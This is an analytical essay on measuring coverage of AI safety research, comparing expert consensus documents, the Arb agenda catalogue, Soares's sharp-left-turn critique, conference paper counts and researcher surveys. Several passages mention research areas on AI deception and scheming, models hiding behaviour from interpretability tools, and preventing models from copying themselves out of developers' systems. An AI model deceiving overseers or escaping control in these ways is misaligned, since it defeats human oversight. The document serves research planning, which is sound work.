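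The Singapore Consensus aims to identify points of broad agreement, so it is a useful guide for a government that wants to fund research few experts would object to. It is a poor place to find unusual problems, because an idea that only three people take seriously would probably not survive several rounds of comments from a hundred. A list by one person can keep such ideas, but it can also keep that person's mistakes.

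Official lists also change in response to events. The 2025 edition of the Singapore document had three main areas. The 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A problem that has not yet caused an incident, such as a superintelligent system escaping confinement, would have to gain the same prominence for some other reason.

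Comparing the Arb catalogue with the Singapore document would show false gaps, because the catalogue excludes resilience research and most work on misuse. Close agreement between the two would be weak evidence of completeness, because they are not independent. The Arb compilers cite the Singapore document as a related review. They also thank Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, and two of its other contributors, Mary Phuong and Tan Zhi-Xuan, for their help.

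A problem on a list may need something other than new research. On child safety and abusive images, Casper and Mindermann judge that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards. More generally, they say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If a catalogue shows few agendas on such a problem, that doesn't mean more researchers should move into it.

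*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes this distinction part of its list. It covers the stages of risk management from planning to mitigation, and separates problems on which scientists lack a consensus from those where AI safety practice conflicts with established ways of managing risk. It also identifies who is best placed to deal with each problem. Similar labels would improve davidad's list by showing that formal verification might help with an incomprehensible plan, while dealing with a race between developers also requires agreements that no laboratory can make alone.

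Not all AI companies publish their own research agendas. The Arb compilers found a public alignment agenda for Google DeepMind, several documents that together serve as one for Anthropic, and none for OpenAI, although OpenAI has many safety teams and publishes some of their results. A reviewer would have to infer OpenAI's priorities from its papers, which do not show what it considered and decided not to pursue.

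### Soares's argument that most plans miss the hardest part

Counting agendas by problem treats every problem as equally important. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on alignment, thinks one technical difficulty matters more than most and hardly anyone is working on it. In 2022 he explained his reasons by going through alignment plans one by one.

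In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares traces the difficulty to what he calls the sharp left turn. At some point a system's abilities may rapidly extend to subjects far beyond its training, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not extend in the same way. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people eventually became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of their new ability also came from culture and books, which selection did not shape in the way it shaped their genes. An AI system might likewise gain abilities from outside the training process that was supposed to keep it safe.

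Soares then asks what would happen to each of several proposals after the turn. One proposal is to train a system to be truthful, so that developers can ask it whether it is plotting against them. He replies that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truthfulness is a harder target than diamond, because somebody must decide what counts as manipulation and what a person can honestly leave unsaid.

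Another proposal is to train a second system to report what the first has learned. If the first system suddenly develops new concepts, the second may no longer be able to interpret them. If the second system develops just as quickly, developers face their original problem again, because they have to keep the second system honest through its own sharp left turn.

Soares makes a similar point about dividing AI into many narrow services. He expects that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would be general enough to bring the whole problem back.

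Soares is more positive about interpretability and thinks people should do more of it. To solve the hard problem, though, the tools would have to keep working on a system's difficult new concepts, the system would have to be unusually easy to direct, and researchers would need to understand it well enough to direct it. He doubts that any of these conditions will be met. He thinks John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions does attack the problem. Its central idea is that very different minds may arrive at concepts in a common format. If researchers could master that format, they might be able to find a particular concept inside an alien mind and point the system at it. Soares doubts that this will work either, but he believes it would matter if it did.

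He wrote the piece as a series of conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he might have misunderstood them. He also said he was summarising his views without giving his full arguments. His previous post, *A central AI alignment problem*, makes the broader claim that almost nobody is focusing on the technical challenges that seem to him "most central and unavoidable".

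If Soares is right, the table of thirteen problems is misleading in the row with the most agendas, goal misgeneralization, which has 29. This is the listed problem closest to his concern, and he would probably say that most of the 29 agendas deal with milder forms of it and would fail at the sharp left turn. But he was writing about the proposals of 2022, so we can't infer from his post how many of these 2025 agendas he would reject.

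One reply is that the comparison with evolution is weaker evidence than it seems, because no one guided natural selection to keep human goals in line with reproduction, whereas AI developers can look for bad goals during training and correct them. Soares attributes this reply to two of his imaginary critics, who add that a little cleverness might be enough. He answers that he has considered many clever ideas and expects them to fail, and he asks the critics for specific ones. Neither side has shown what a system far more capable than today's would do.

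A second reply is that Soares describes the turn too loosely for anyone to design research around it. A researcher could instead list the ways a system might gain new abilities, such as reasoning in longer chains or continuing to learn after release, and ask whether a safety method would fail in each case. If the method works in every case anyone can describe, Soares ought to explain what danger is left. His defenders can answer that the most dangerous case may be one nobody can yet describe, and that turning a vague worry into a definite problem is often the hardest part of research. I find the demand for concrete cases more persuasive as a way of choosing projects, but it favours problems that people already understand.

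Soares says that solving this problem would be necessary but not sufficient, and he supports work on the others, so the disagreement is mostly about how to divide effort among the problems. A table of problems also leaves out what each agenda assumes. According to the compilers, hopes for the everyday adjustment of models rest on several assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth and that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Soares expects nearly the opposite. If he is right, every agenda that relies on those assumptions could fail at once, even if together they appear to cover many different problems.

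The catalogue's compilers partly record this by labelling many agendas with the case they are aimed at. The cases range from optimistic, where systems do not readily deceive people or pursue long-term goals, to worst-case, where they seek power and deceive without having practised. The label is little evidence that the method would work in that case. For example, extracting latent knowledge is labelled worst-case, but Soares expects it to fail at the sharp left turn.

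### What the catalogue leaves out

The Arb compilers are also likely to miss problems like Soares's central one, because they favour problems that are already well defined. A researcher who has spent the year trying to state a problem properly may have nothing for them to link to. The compilers checked with most of the people involved for overlooked work, then moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list of three entries at the end.

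Private work is missing too, since the compilers used only public information. The everyday adjustment of models is one of the largest agendas, but the entries on doing this during and after initial training list only 18 outputs in total, compared with 44 for sparse coding. Much of this work goes into products, and companies have little reason to publish the details. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company has already tried an approach that looks neglected, or whether it failed.

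The compilers generally record few failures, so readers can learn little from the list about which ideas researchers have properly tested and abandoned. The "graveyard" of inactive agendas has only two entries in the 2025 edition: about half of the work at FAIR, Meta's long-running AI research laboratory, and an agenda on the science of evaluations. Some active entries also link to negative results.

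The categories depend on the compilers' judgement. They tried to have an AI system revise the taxonomy from the papers upwards, which might have checked their own view of the field, but the results weren't very good. In 2024 their main division was between work on controlling models and work on understanding them, and in 2025 they changed it to separate methods that treat a model as a black box from methods that look inside it. They warn that the taxonomy is specific to its year, so an agenda that appears or disappears between editions may only have moved to another category.

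After publication, a commenter pointed out that the review's entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, listed three works under titles that did not exist, though the links led to real work with other titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist and gave a placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. The compilers had used language models to extract details from pages, but they said in another comment that they had written the review entirely themselves.

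They have since corrected the entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which now gives the titles of three real papers and omits the invented critique. Because the original links were right, the mistake would not have affected a count of outputs, but it could have misled anyone who relied on the titles to judge what the company was doing. The commenter did not know how many other entries had the same fault. Anyone using the catalogue to decide that an approach is neglected should first open the linked papers and ask someone who works in the area what is missing.

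## Counting published papers by approach

Counting papers shows how much published work each approach has received, whereas a tally of agendas gives an agenda with two papers the same weight as one with forty. The person counting uses judgement to choose a corpus (a fixed body of papers, such as everything accepted at certain conferences), decide which of them are safety papers and put each one in a category, then calculates each category's share of the total.

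A person, a keyword search or a language model can sort the papers into categories. A person understands context but can't read 70,000 abstracts. A keyword search can cover that many, but a search for "alignment" can also return papers about lining up two medical images. A language model can usually tell these uses apart, though it also makes mistakes, and its results depend on the definitions in its instructions.

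### Safety papers at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers published from 2020 to 2025 in the main tracks of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, but the results also show how published safety work divides among approaches.

Silva chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' safety policies. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Most work on discrimination and privacy went into a separate ethics class, and the robustness of specialised systems, such as image classifiers, went into a reliability class.

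A DeepSeek model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, read each title and abstract and picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second DeepSeek model, given longer instructions, dropped those in which safety was a side issue and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 a main subdomain from a list of 19.

| Group | Papers | Share | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 779 | 35.7% | Interpretability 761, monitoring 18 |
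| Robustness, defence and systemic control | 549 | 25.2% | Red-teaming 422, adversarial robustness 127 |
| Capability control and unlearning | 398 | 18.2% | Alignment training 398 |
| Threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations | 259 | 11.9% | Safeguards 124, harm and trustworthiness evaluations 91, scheming and deception 14, third-party auditing 13, dangerous-capability evaluations 11, model organisms 3, control 2, biorisk 1 |
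| Scalable oversight and value learning | 132 | 6.0% | Scalable oversight 113, multi-agent safety 19 |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 37 | 1.7% | Agent foundations 37 |
| Technical governance and policy | 28 | 1.3% | Policy and governance 21, strategy and forecasting 6, AI welfare 1 |

Interpretability accounts for 34.9 per cent of the papers, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for 19.3 per cent and alignment training for 18.2 per cent. Together they make up 72 per cent. Evenness, which is 1 when all shares are equal, is 0.66 across the 19 subdomains. The entropy is 2.79 bits, about what seven equally popular subdomains would give. Sorting the same papers into the seven broader groups raises the evenness to 0.81.

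Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together have 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. Silva concludes that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent from the conferences. The counts don't fully support this, because each paper is assigned only one main subdomain. A paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception may be counted under interpretability, and much alignment training is meant to prevent the same disasters.

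The safety papers are more alike in their methods than in their subjects. About 94 per cent rely on automated metrics, while 0.8 per cent use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4 per cent audit a system. About 1 per cent study people, compared with 10.5 per cent in the ethics class. This shortage of human studies matters most for scalable oversight, because a method might work well with a simulated judge but fail with a tired person who trusts the machine too much. The safety class contains only about 24 human studies, so most of its 113 papers on scalable oversight must lack one.

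Silva found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. These counts are low partly because the sorting rules put most work on social bias under ethics, as Silva acknowledges. A measure that doesn't depend on those rules gave a similar result. Of the 254 papers in either class that focus on race, 3 describe the harm in safety terms.

Silva also reports that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. General references to catastrophic risk did not count as mentions, so the other 89 per cent may still be concerned with people.

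### How reliable the categories are

To check the labels, Silva had Gemma, a model from a different family, sort samples of the same papers. The models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was central enough. Most papers pass the second test, so chance could account for much of the agreement on it.

One author then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. The first screening did worst, with the author siding with it in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, it had kept papers it should have dropped, an error the second stage was designed to catch. These results don't show how often both models made the same mistake.

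The human check did not cover the subdomains. The two models chose the same broad group 85 per cent of the time, but there is no separate figure for the 19 subdomains. The tiny shares could easily be wrong, though the large ones are probably about right. If the model misfiled 1 per cent of the safety papers, that would be about 22 papers, nearly as many as the 28 on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk.

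The corpus also omits workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Those tracks are a natural place to publish new dangerous-capability evaluations. The count of 11 papers on these evaluations therefore probably understates the amount of work on them.

### Why other counts give different totals

For 2025 alone, Silva counts 1,282 safety papers, or 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counts more than 2,000, or about 12 per cent, from a slightly smaller pool.

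Most of the difference probably comes from how safety is defined. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for safety terms, and their definition includes fairness, hate speech and misinformation, much of which Silva classes as ethics. Adding Silva's 1,213 ethics papers from 2025 to the safety papers raises the share to 12.4 per cent and almost closes the gap between the totals, though the two sets of papers may not be the same.

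The keyword search is also less precise. Its general safety terms include "risk" and "threat", which many papers use in passing or in a technical sense. Chalkidis and Søgaard chose narrower phrases for some topics, such as "child abuse" instead of "child", but they had too many papers to check the matches by hand. They say they care about trends more than exact numbers.

This count groups papers by the kind of harm they address, so it can show that a harm is neglected but not how much work uses interpretability or any other method. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. From 2022 to 2025, the count includes two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. The true numbers may be higher, since a search for particular words misses papers that describe the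 problem differently.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* combines the two methods, using a keyword filter and then a language model to reduce 102,329 conference papers to 6,442 on safety or ethics. It used keywords alone to separate safety from ethics, and 2,874 papers matched only safety terms. Among the papers that Silva matched across the two datasets, *Mind the Gap!* had labelled 1,882 as safety. Silva's first screening classed only 27 per cent of these as safety, with 31 per cent in reliability and 32 per cent in general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81 per cent of the ethics papers, so researchers seem to have a much clearer shared idea of AI ethics than of AI safety.

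*Mind the Gap!* mainly examines who works with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of co-author links joined people in the same category. Safety researchers therefore seldom write with ethics researchers, who more often study AI's effects on people. This may help explain why so few safety papers study those effects.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. Four are on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Navaie fixed these numbers in advance, so they don't measure how common each approach is. Navaie assessed how well researchers had tested and reported their claims, which is closer to depth than breadth.

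None of the ten papers cites a replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28 per cent. The measure also undercounts checks, because a paper can't cite one done after it appears. Only the four papers on red-teaming and robustness, where such testing is the subject, report worst-case or adversarial results. Nine of the ten discuss the limits of their findings in some detail. Navaie coded all ten alone and is preparing a sample of at least 30 with a second coder.

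### Company papers and incentives

A few companies own the most capable systems, so others may struggle to fill gaps in those companies' research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew up a list of 11 approaches from earlier research agendas and expert advice, then searched the companies' websites and arXiv for papers. They sorted the papers into these approaches by hand, using a language model as a check.

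The study found 80 papers across nine of the eleven approaches and none in the other two. It also assessed whether each approach would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Approach | Papers | Main incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may help in designing better models, but customers rarely notice |
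| Robustness | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and allows use in high-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some remedies would make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable answers could open new markets |
| Safety by design | 2 | Offers little to current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law and prevents leaks |
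| Model organisms (models built to show a dangerous trait) | 1 | Could alarm the public or create legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that cooperate are useful, but blame for joint failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Could allow the use of models nobody fully trusts, but brings little publicity |

The two largest approaches account for 50 of the 80 papers. The largest includes both training on people's ratings, which improves a chatbot immediately, and debate between AI systems, which was still years from practical use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that bring benefits soonest, so this approach could have a high paper count even if its more speculative work is neglected.

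Incentives can also affect the quality of the work. Companies have good reason to develop safety evaluations, but they also have good reason to develop ones that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought that governments and charities might need to support evaluations no matter how many papers the companies wrote.

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would stay neglected without outside support. It also predicted that companies would do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

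The field has grown a great deal since, and 59 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count date from 2025. Silva doesn't separate company papers from the rest, so the count can't test the predictions directly, but it shows that some of these subjects remained rare at conferences. Silva found 3 papers on model organisms, 2 on control and 19 on multi-agent safety over all six years. Control was nevertheless established enough to have its own entry in the 2025 Arb catalogue, which also covers preprints and blog posts.

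In 2025, California and New York adopted laws about the safety frameworks of companies that build the most capable models. Silva notes that most existing frameworks set thresholds for loss of control and for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The laws therefore give companies a further reason to test for those dangers, but little reason to study interactions between different companies' systems.

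### From few papers to a gap

A category's share of papers can fall while its output grows, if the field as a whole grows faster. In Silva's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, but the number of papers rose from 6, out of only 34, to about 8. The interpretability group's share fell from 56 to 33 per cent, although its output rose from 19 papers to more than 400.

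An approach's share of published papers also doesn't measure how deeply it has been studied, so even a rough pilot like Navaie's adds information that a count of thousands of papers can't provide.

Like the Arb catalogue, paper counts miss private work. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research especially likely to stay unpublished, since a paper that explains a defence can help an attacker get round it. Outsiders can't build on private work, so there may be a gap in public knowledge even if a company has filled it internally.

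The search can miss relevant papers. Delaney and colleagues point out that their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is partly a result of their search rules. DeepMind researchers had created Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, but the title of the follow-up paper contained none of the search terms. Other relevant papers weren't counted because their first author was from outside DeepMind. The company also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research.

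The choice of corpus can have a similar effect. Safety evaluations made up 11 per cent of the company papers, while dangerous-capability evaluations made up 0.5 per cent of Silva's conference papers. The company category is broader, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Someone who looked only at conference papers might fund work that companies and government institutes were already doing.

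Some problems also need fewer papers than others. One proof that a method cannot work might settle a theoretical question, while interpretability researchers may need to repeat their work on each new kind of model. Effort can go into things other than papers. Unlearning has only two papers in the company count, yet Google DeepMind ran a competition on it that drew entries from more than a thousand teams. Safety by design also has two, but one programme in that category, davidad's Safeguarded AI, had £59 million from a British government agency.

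High counts need the same scrutiny. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers choose problems that are easy to measure and likely to give quick results, and that universities tend to follow companies' priorities. They say this explanation rests heavily on their own impressions, but parts of it fit the data. Researchers can do useful interpretability work without the largest models, and an automated test is much cheaper than a study of people. Red-teaming researchers also get something new to attack with each new model.

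A large category may contain few distinct ideas. Near-duplicate papers can show that a result holds more widely, but they add little to the breadth of the search. None of these studies measured how many of the 422 red-teaming papers offer a new kind of attack and how many apply a familiar one to another model. To estimate this, someone could draw 50 of the papers at random and ask specialists to group those whose methods would probably fail for the same reason. If the specialists found only five groups, the 422 papers would contain far less variety than their number suggests, whereas forty groups would mean that the category covers many different methods.

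A low count of papers is stronger evidence of a gap when there is a separate reason to expect neglect. For model organisms, the count found only one paper, and companies also had reasons to avoid the subject. But Delaney and colleagues credited Anthropic researchers with pioneering that work and thought the company might continue it against its commercial interests. A funder who wanted to know whether the company had continued would need to ask the researchers.

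## Asking researchers which areas are covered

A researcher at an AI company may know that colleagues spent six months on an idea and dropped it, although no paper or catalogue records the attempt. Assessors can use a survey to collect that kind of knowledge and to ask researchers directly which areas are covered.

### The coverage question

AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. Nearly all of them came through a post on LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not think that current research agendas strongly cover the space of plausible approaches, or that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).

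Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the statement about being on track, the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". AE Studio states on its website that less than 10 per cent of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed before AGI. Berg and colleagues summarise only the general direction of the answers about coverage, but readers can calculate the percentages from the anonymised data AE Studio released with its *alignment survey dashboard*.

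A rating on a five-point scale can't show whether a respondent who doubted the coverage had a particular neglected approach in mind or only suspected that better ideas were still to be found. The survey also included an optional question about what was neglected and why, and Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarise the replies. Several people wanted more work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Some named research on brain-like AGI, meaning systems that would work somewhat like human brains. But AE Studio later told a commenter that respondents had made few practical proposals for bringing in other disciplines. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers were dissatisfied than that particular approaches were missing.

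Berg and colleagues conclude that people should pursue more neglected approaches. They acknowledge their enthusiasm for such work, which is also AE Studio's research strategy. The answers about coverage support their conclusion better than the answers about whether research is on track. Someone could think that interpretability is the right approach but expect it to succeed ten years too late, and the remedy might then be more people working on interpretability. Respondents were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be, so it's unlikely that many of them thought the existing work was useless.

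### Which directions researchers favoured

Respondents also rated how promising they found research directions that AE Studio took from the first edition of the Arb catalogue. Evaluations and interpretability came first. Methods for changing the behaviour of current models, such as removing deception or editing a model directly, came second. Plans to have AI systems solve alignment came third, and theoretical work, including provably safe designs, came last.

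A researcher can rank interpretability highly and still doubt that the field is on track, because the best available approach may not be good enough. Berg and colleagues suspect instead that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious, and that the field has settled on a local optimum, a choice that looks better than its close neighbours but is not the best overall. Respondents weren't asked why they preferred one direction to another, so the survey can't test this explanation. Berg and colleagues also note that the neglected approaches they favour would mostly fall under theory, the least popular group.

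The survey then asked respondents to predict the community's answers, and they predicted the ranking very accurately. This is weaker evidence of mutual understanding than it seems, because the predictions would match the real answers perfectly if every respondent assumed that everyone else agreed with them. Respondents can't have assumed this throughout, however, because they misjudged one another on several other questions. For example, they wrongly expected the community to see progress in AI capabilities and alignment research as incompatible.

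Accurately predicting colleagues' views could even be bad for coverage, because a researcher who knows that colleagues have little enthusiasm for theory also knows that a theoretical project will be harder to explain to an employer or a mentor. An accurate prediction also isn't evidence that the colleagues' views are correct.

### Who answered

AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each one who took part. A commenter on the recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, asked who counted as an alignment researcher, and the company encouraged anyone associated with alignment to respond. Most respondents were under 30, and about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more. Eighteen per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

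One reader commented on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the results, that he had abandoned the survey because it was long and asked about things that didn't interest him. He expected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. It also listed organisations represented in the sample, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, though a single respondent was enough for an organisation to be listed.

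Experience affected at least one answer. About 55 per cent of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or slowing AI development, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had not. Berg and colleagues say stricter rules about whom to include did not change their main results.

Some outside evidence supports the ranking of directions. In the same comments, a representative of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, reported that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had a similar ranking, with evaluations and interpretability ahead of oversight and control, and theory last. No comparable check exists for the answers on coverage.

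A parallel survey, which AE Studio advertised in the same way, did less well. Its roughly 250 respondents from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, generally rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disputed this ranking, citing much larger samples in which global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk and animal welfare was well behind both. If recruiting through a forum post can produce the wrong ranking of causes, it could also produce the wrong ranking of research directions.

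The survey is more than two years old, and researchers might answer differently today. No later survey appears to have repeated the coverage question. The closest is a 2026 set of polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares the answers of 14 invited researchers with those of Effective Altruism Forum readers, who cast 1,444 votes across 15 polls.

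One statement was that, at the margin, preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale matters more than preventing it from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum readers −1.2. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI systems, and at least two others were especially concerned with suffering. CaML accepted the criticism. With a panel this small, the choice of whom to invite can determine which research looks neglected.

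Another poll concerned mechanistic interpretability, one of the directions AE Studio's respondents had liked best. Of the forum readers, 84 per cent agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split. If the forum readers are right, interpretability could attract many researchers and still fail where people most need it.

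### A panel rates 105 areas

A more detailed approach is to ask researchers about specific research areas one at a time. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a version of this, a table rating how neglected various research problems were. The ratings came only from Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who wrote the paper, so a reader could not tell how many other researchers would have agreed.

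The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put similar questions to a panel in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which divided technical research into 105 sub-areas. The institute invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers used in the survey as examples of the sub-areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and could skip any sub-area within them. They made 546 assessments, or about five for each sub-area.

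For each sub-area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The first, for importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, which meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, for tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These were the top five, with the number of raters in brackets:

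| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
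| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The first-place ranking is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one of the three people who rated importance had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the average would have fallen to 4.33 and the score to 18.4, putting the area sixth. The area that did place sixth, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, scored 18.59 from 16 raters. Its position is much more secure because the same change by one person would lower its average importance by only about 0.13. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional and call the survey one piece of evidence among many.

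The broad pattern is more believable than the exact order. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn came near the bottom. AE Studio's respondents also put evaluations high and theory low, although AE Studio recruited them differently and set no budget or deadline. The theory categories in the two surveys weren't quite the same, since AE Studio's included provably safe designs.

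O'Brien and colleagues could not rank another 29 sub-areas, more than a quarter of the list, because too few experts rated them. This seriously limits the survey's use for finding gaps. Few people may have rated an area because few people work on it, so the unranked areas could include some of the most neglected ones. They could equally include busy areas whose researchers ignored the invitation. O'Brien and colleagues contacted 45 more experts in categories with few responses, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

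A high score doesn't show that an area lacks researchers either, because the panel didn't have to estimate how much work was already under way. The tractability question partly reflects existing work, since an extra $10 million usually achieves less in an area that already has plenty of money, so it combines what 80,000 Hours would call tractability and neglectedness. But a popular area can still score well if it could use more money. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities still have too little funding, even though companies, charities and government institutes all work on them.

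The scores also measure how strongly people agree rather than how much good they expect. Ten experts who are certain that an area would reduce risk by a modest but significant amount would all give it a 5. An area that might remove most of the risk, but might well achieve nothing, would probably get a lower average. This matters for coverage because an approach that is unlikely to work, but would greatly reduce risk if it did, may be the kind that needs a first serious test.

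The formula also does not subtract any harm that research might do. One respondent worried that research in the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, would help developers build more capable systems and so offset the safety benefits.

### What a budget and a deadline leave out

A survey that asks where extra effort should go needs to specify how much extra effort is available. *Survey of AI safety* reports how people at an AI safety event would allocate resources, and they leaned slightly against giving more to work on takeover by misaligned AI. A commenter guessed that some attendees had voted to expand everything, while others had assumed a fixed total in which more for one area meant less for another. If so, an average of their answers would be hard to interpret.

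O'Brien and colleagues avoided this confusion by naming a sum and a period. The cost, as they acknowledge, is that their scores mark down research that is slow or expensive. They list separately the nine areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability:

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
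| Securing the supply chain and the development process | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and security keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Isolating the computers on which models run | 4.57 | 3.43 |
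| Detecting modified models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Six of the nine are security problems. Access control has a promise score of only about 13. If the question had offered $100 million over five years and the same people had rated access control's tractability at 4.25, its score would have been 20.19, level with third place, even though their views of the research itself would not have changed.

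A low rating for tractability can mean that $10 million is too little, that two years is too short, or that nobody knows how to begin. More money would help in the first case, but probably not much in the last. For the security problems, O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million. Eliciting latent knowledge may be a different kind of problem, because researchers still disagree about whether any known method could work on a very capable system.

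Average ratings can hide disagreement, since a 3.5 could come from a panel that was mildly positive throughout or from one split between enthusiasts and sceptics. O'Brien and colleagues report that experts agreed most about evaluation and monitoring, and disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms. If the aim is to give each plausible approach enough work to show whether it deserves more, sharp disagreement about an approach is a reason to run the experiment that would settle it, even when the average rating is unimpressive.

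### Shared blind spots

Respondents can rate only what is on the list. O'Brien and colleagues began with a published review of safety problems in language models, consulted about 15 experts and ran a pilot. Respondents still suggested 16 more research directions, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that their list had not fully covered even existing research. Knowing how many people made each suggestion would be useful, because if nearly all 16 came from one person each, the Good-Turing method would imply that further respondents would have added more.

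Recruitment also narrowed the range of answers. O'Brien and colleagues found most of their experts through papers on the listed sub-areas, so someone with an unlisted idea and no paper on those sub-areas was unlikely to be invited. AE Studio's survey was open to more people, but it reached readers of one website and their contacts.

Asking more people of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Suppose each expert's rating of an area is off by a personal error with standard deviation σₚ, and that all the experts also share an error with standard deviation σₛ, perhaps because they read the same influential essays. The typical error in the average of n ratings is then

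√(σₛ² + σₚ²/n)

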